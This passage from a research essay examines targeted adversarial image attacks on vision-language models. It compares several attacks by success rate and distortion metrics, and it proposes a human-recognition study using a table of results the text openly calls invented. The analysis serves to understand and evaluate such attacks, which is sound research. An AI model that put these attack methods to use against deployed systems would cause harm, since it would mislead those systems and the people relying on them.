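| FOA-Attack | 0.217 | 50.4 | 75.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 0.214 | 22.6 | 13.1% |
| M-Attack | 0.209 | 47.7 | 73.8% |
| PSI | 0.192 | 22.1 | 78.6% |

The three attacks that succeeded most often are among the four with the lowest LPIPS. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation with success is −0.64 for LPIPS and −0.55 for BRISQUE, so attacks that distorted the image more tended to transfer less. Eight attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support the idea that attacks succeed by distorting the image more.

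For a single attack, more distortion usually brings more transfer. When Yao and colleagues removed the diffusion model from PSI and raised ε from 12 to 16, the attack's success rate rose from 65.5% to 75.5% and its BRISQUE score worsened from 42 to 51. Raising the budget strengthens whatever pattern an attack produces, but switching attacks changes the pattern itself, which can matter far more than its strength. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that larger changes went with better transfer, since their attacks differed only in the step rule.

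The distortion measures also rank the attacks differently. AnyAttack's LPIPS is about twice SSA-CWA's, but its RMS change is slightly smaller. The LPIPS order matches the one in Zhao and colleagues' user study.

### Why these scores can't identify a visible target

Shuffling small tiles of a perturbation would destroy any horse in it without changing the size of any value, so ε, ℓ1 and ℓ2 would be the same for the original and shuffled perturbations.

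SSIM and LPIPS depend on how the changes fit together, but they compare the altered piano only with the original piano. A faint horse and a faint water stain could therefore lower the similarity by the same amount. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so a perturbation computed to disturb networks might raise LPIPS out of proportion to the change a person sees.

BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to the source or the target. A horse that blends smoothly into the wood of the piano might therefore score better than meaningless speckle, although only the horse is a visible target.

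An encoder could measure how similar the altered image is to the horse photograph, but the attack is designed to increase that similarity. We would therefore expect a high score whether or not a person could find the horse.

### Plotting success against recognition

Replacing the perceptual metrics in Dai and colleagues' curves with human recognition would show whether highly transferable perturbations work by painting a visible target. A researcher would alter images with each attack at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, then ask people and the victim model the same open questions about them.

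The graph would plot how often the victim model classifies the image as the target against how often people name the target. Each attack would have its own curve, traced by increasing its budget. The contrast-stretched overlay of the target photograph would give a baseline curve for how the victim model responds to an ordinary faint picture.

The overlay's budget could go above 16, because the overlay is used here for measurement, not as an attack. It has to be strong enough that people recognise it as often as they recognise the target in the attacks' images. The table shows invented results for two attacks and the overlay.

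| Images | ε | People who name the target | Victim's answers that name the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 2% | 30% |
| Attack A | 8 | 10% | 60% |
| Attack A | 16 | 35% | 85% |
| Attack B | 8 | 20% | 15% |
| Attack B | 16 | 60% | 50% |
| Overlay | 8 | 10% | 8% |
| Overlay | 16 | 35% | 30% |
| Overlay | 32 | 60% | 50% |

At ε = 16, both attacks beat the overlay, so a conventional comparison would count both as improvements. But attack B does no better than the overlay when people recognise the target equally often in both. When 60% of people can name the target, the victim model identifies it in half of the images with either method. Attack B works like a faint picture of the target, though one that is easier to recognise than the overlay within the same budget.

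Attack A, by contrast, makes the victim predict the target far more often than the overlay does. When 35% of people can name the target in either kind of image, the victim predicts it in 85% of attack A's images and 30% of the overlay's. The visible target can't account for most of attack A's success, so the attack must add something that affects the victim more than it affects people.

If 35% of people name the target on average, that could mean that everybody recognises it in about a third of the images, or that about a third of people recognise it in every image. The researcher should therefore also report the attack's success rate against the victim model on images in which nobody named the target. A high rate would be the clearest evidence for the shared-vulnerability account, while a rate near zero would support the faint-picture account.

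If none of 20 viewers name the target in an image, as many as 14% of people might still be able to name it. More viewers would narrow this range, and the researcher could concentrate them on the images where the victim model output the target but none of the first viewers recognised it.

Each viewer should see each source photograph only once, because someone who has noticed the horse on the piano at ε = 16 would look for it at ε = 4. Testing 100 image pairs with three attacks plus the overlay, at four budgets, would require 1,600 images. Twenty viewers per image would give 32,000 answers, or 100 from each of 320 people. Images altered towards other targets would add to this, but the numbers are similar to those in the online experiments on cats and omelettes.

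People and models should both have to name the target's main subject. Otherwise a vague description could count as recognition for the model but not for a person.

The same graph could include PSI, which has no fixed ε, if researchers varied the strength of its nudges instead of the budget. They could then compare attacks with different kinds of limit by how often people recognise the target, without first deciding which pixel norm makes the attacks equal.
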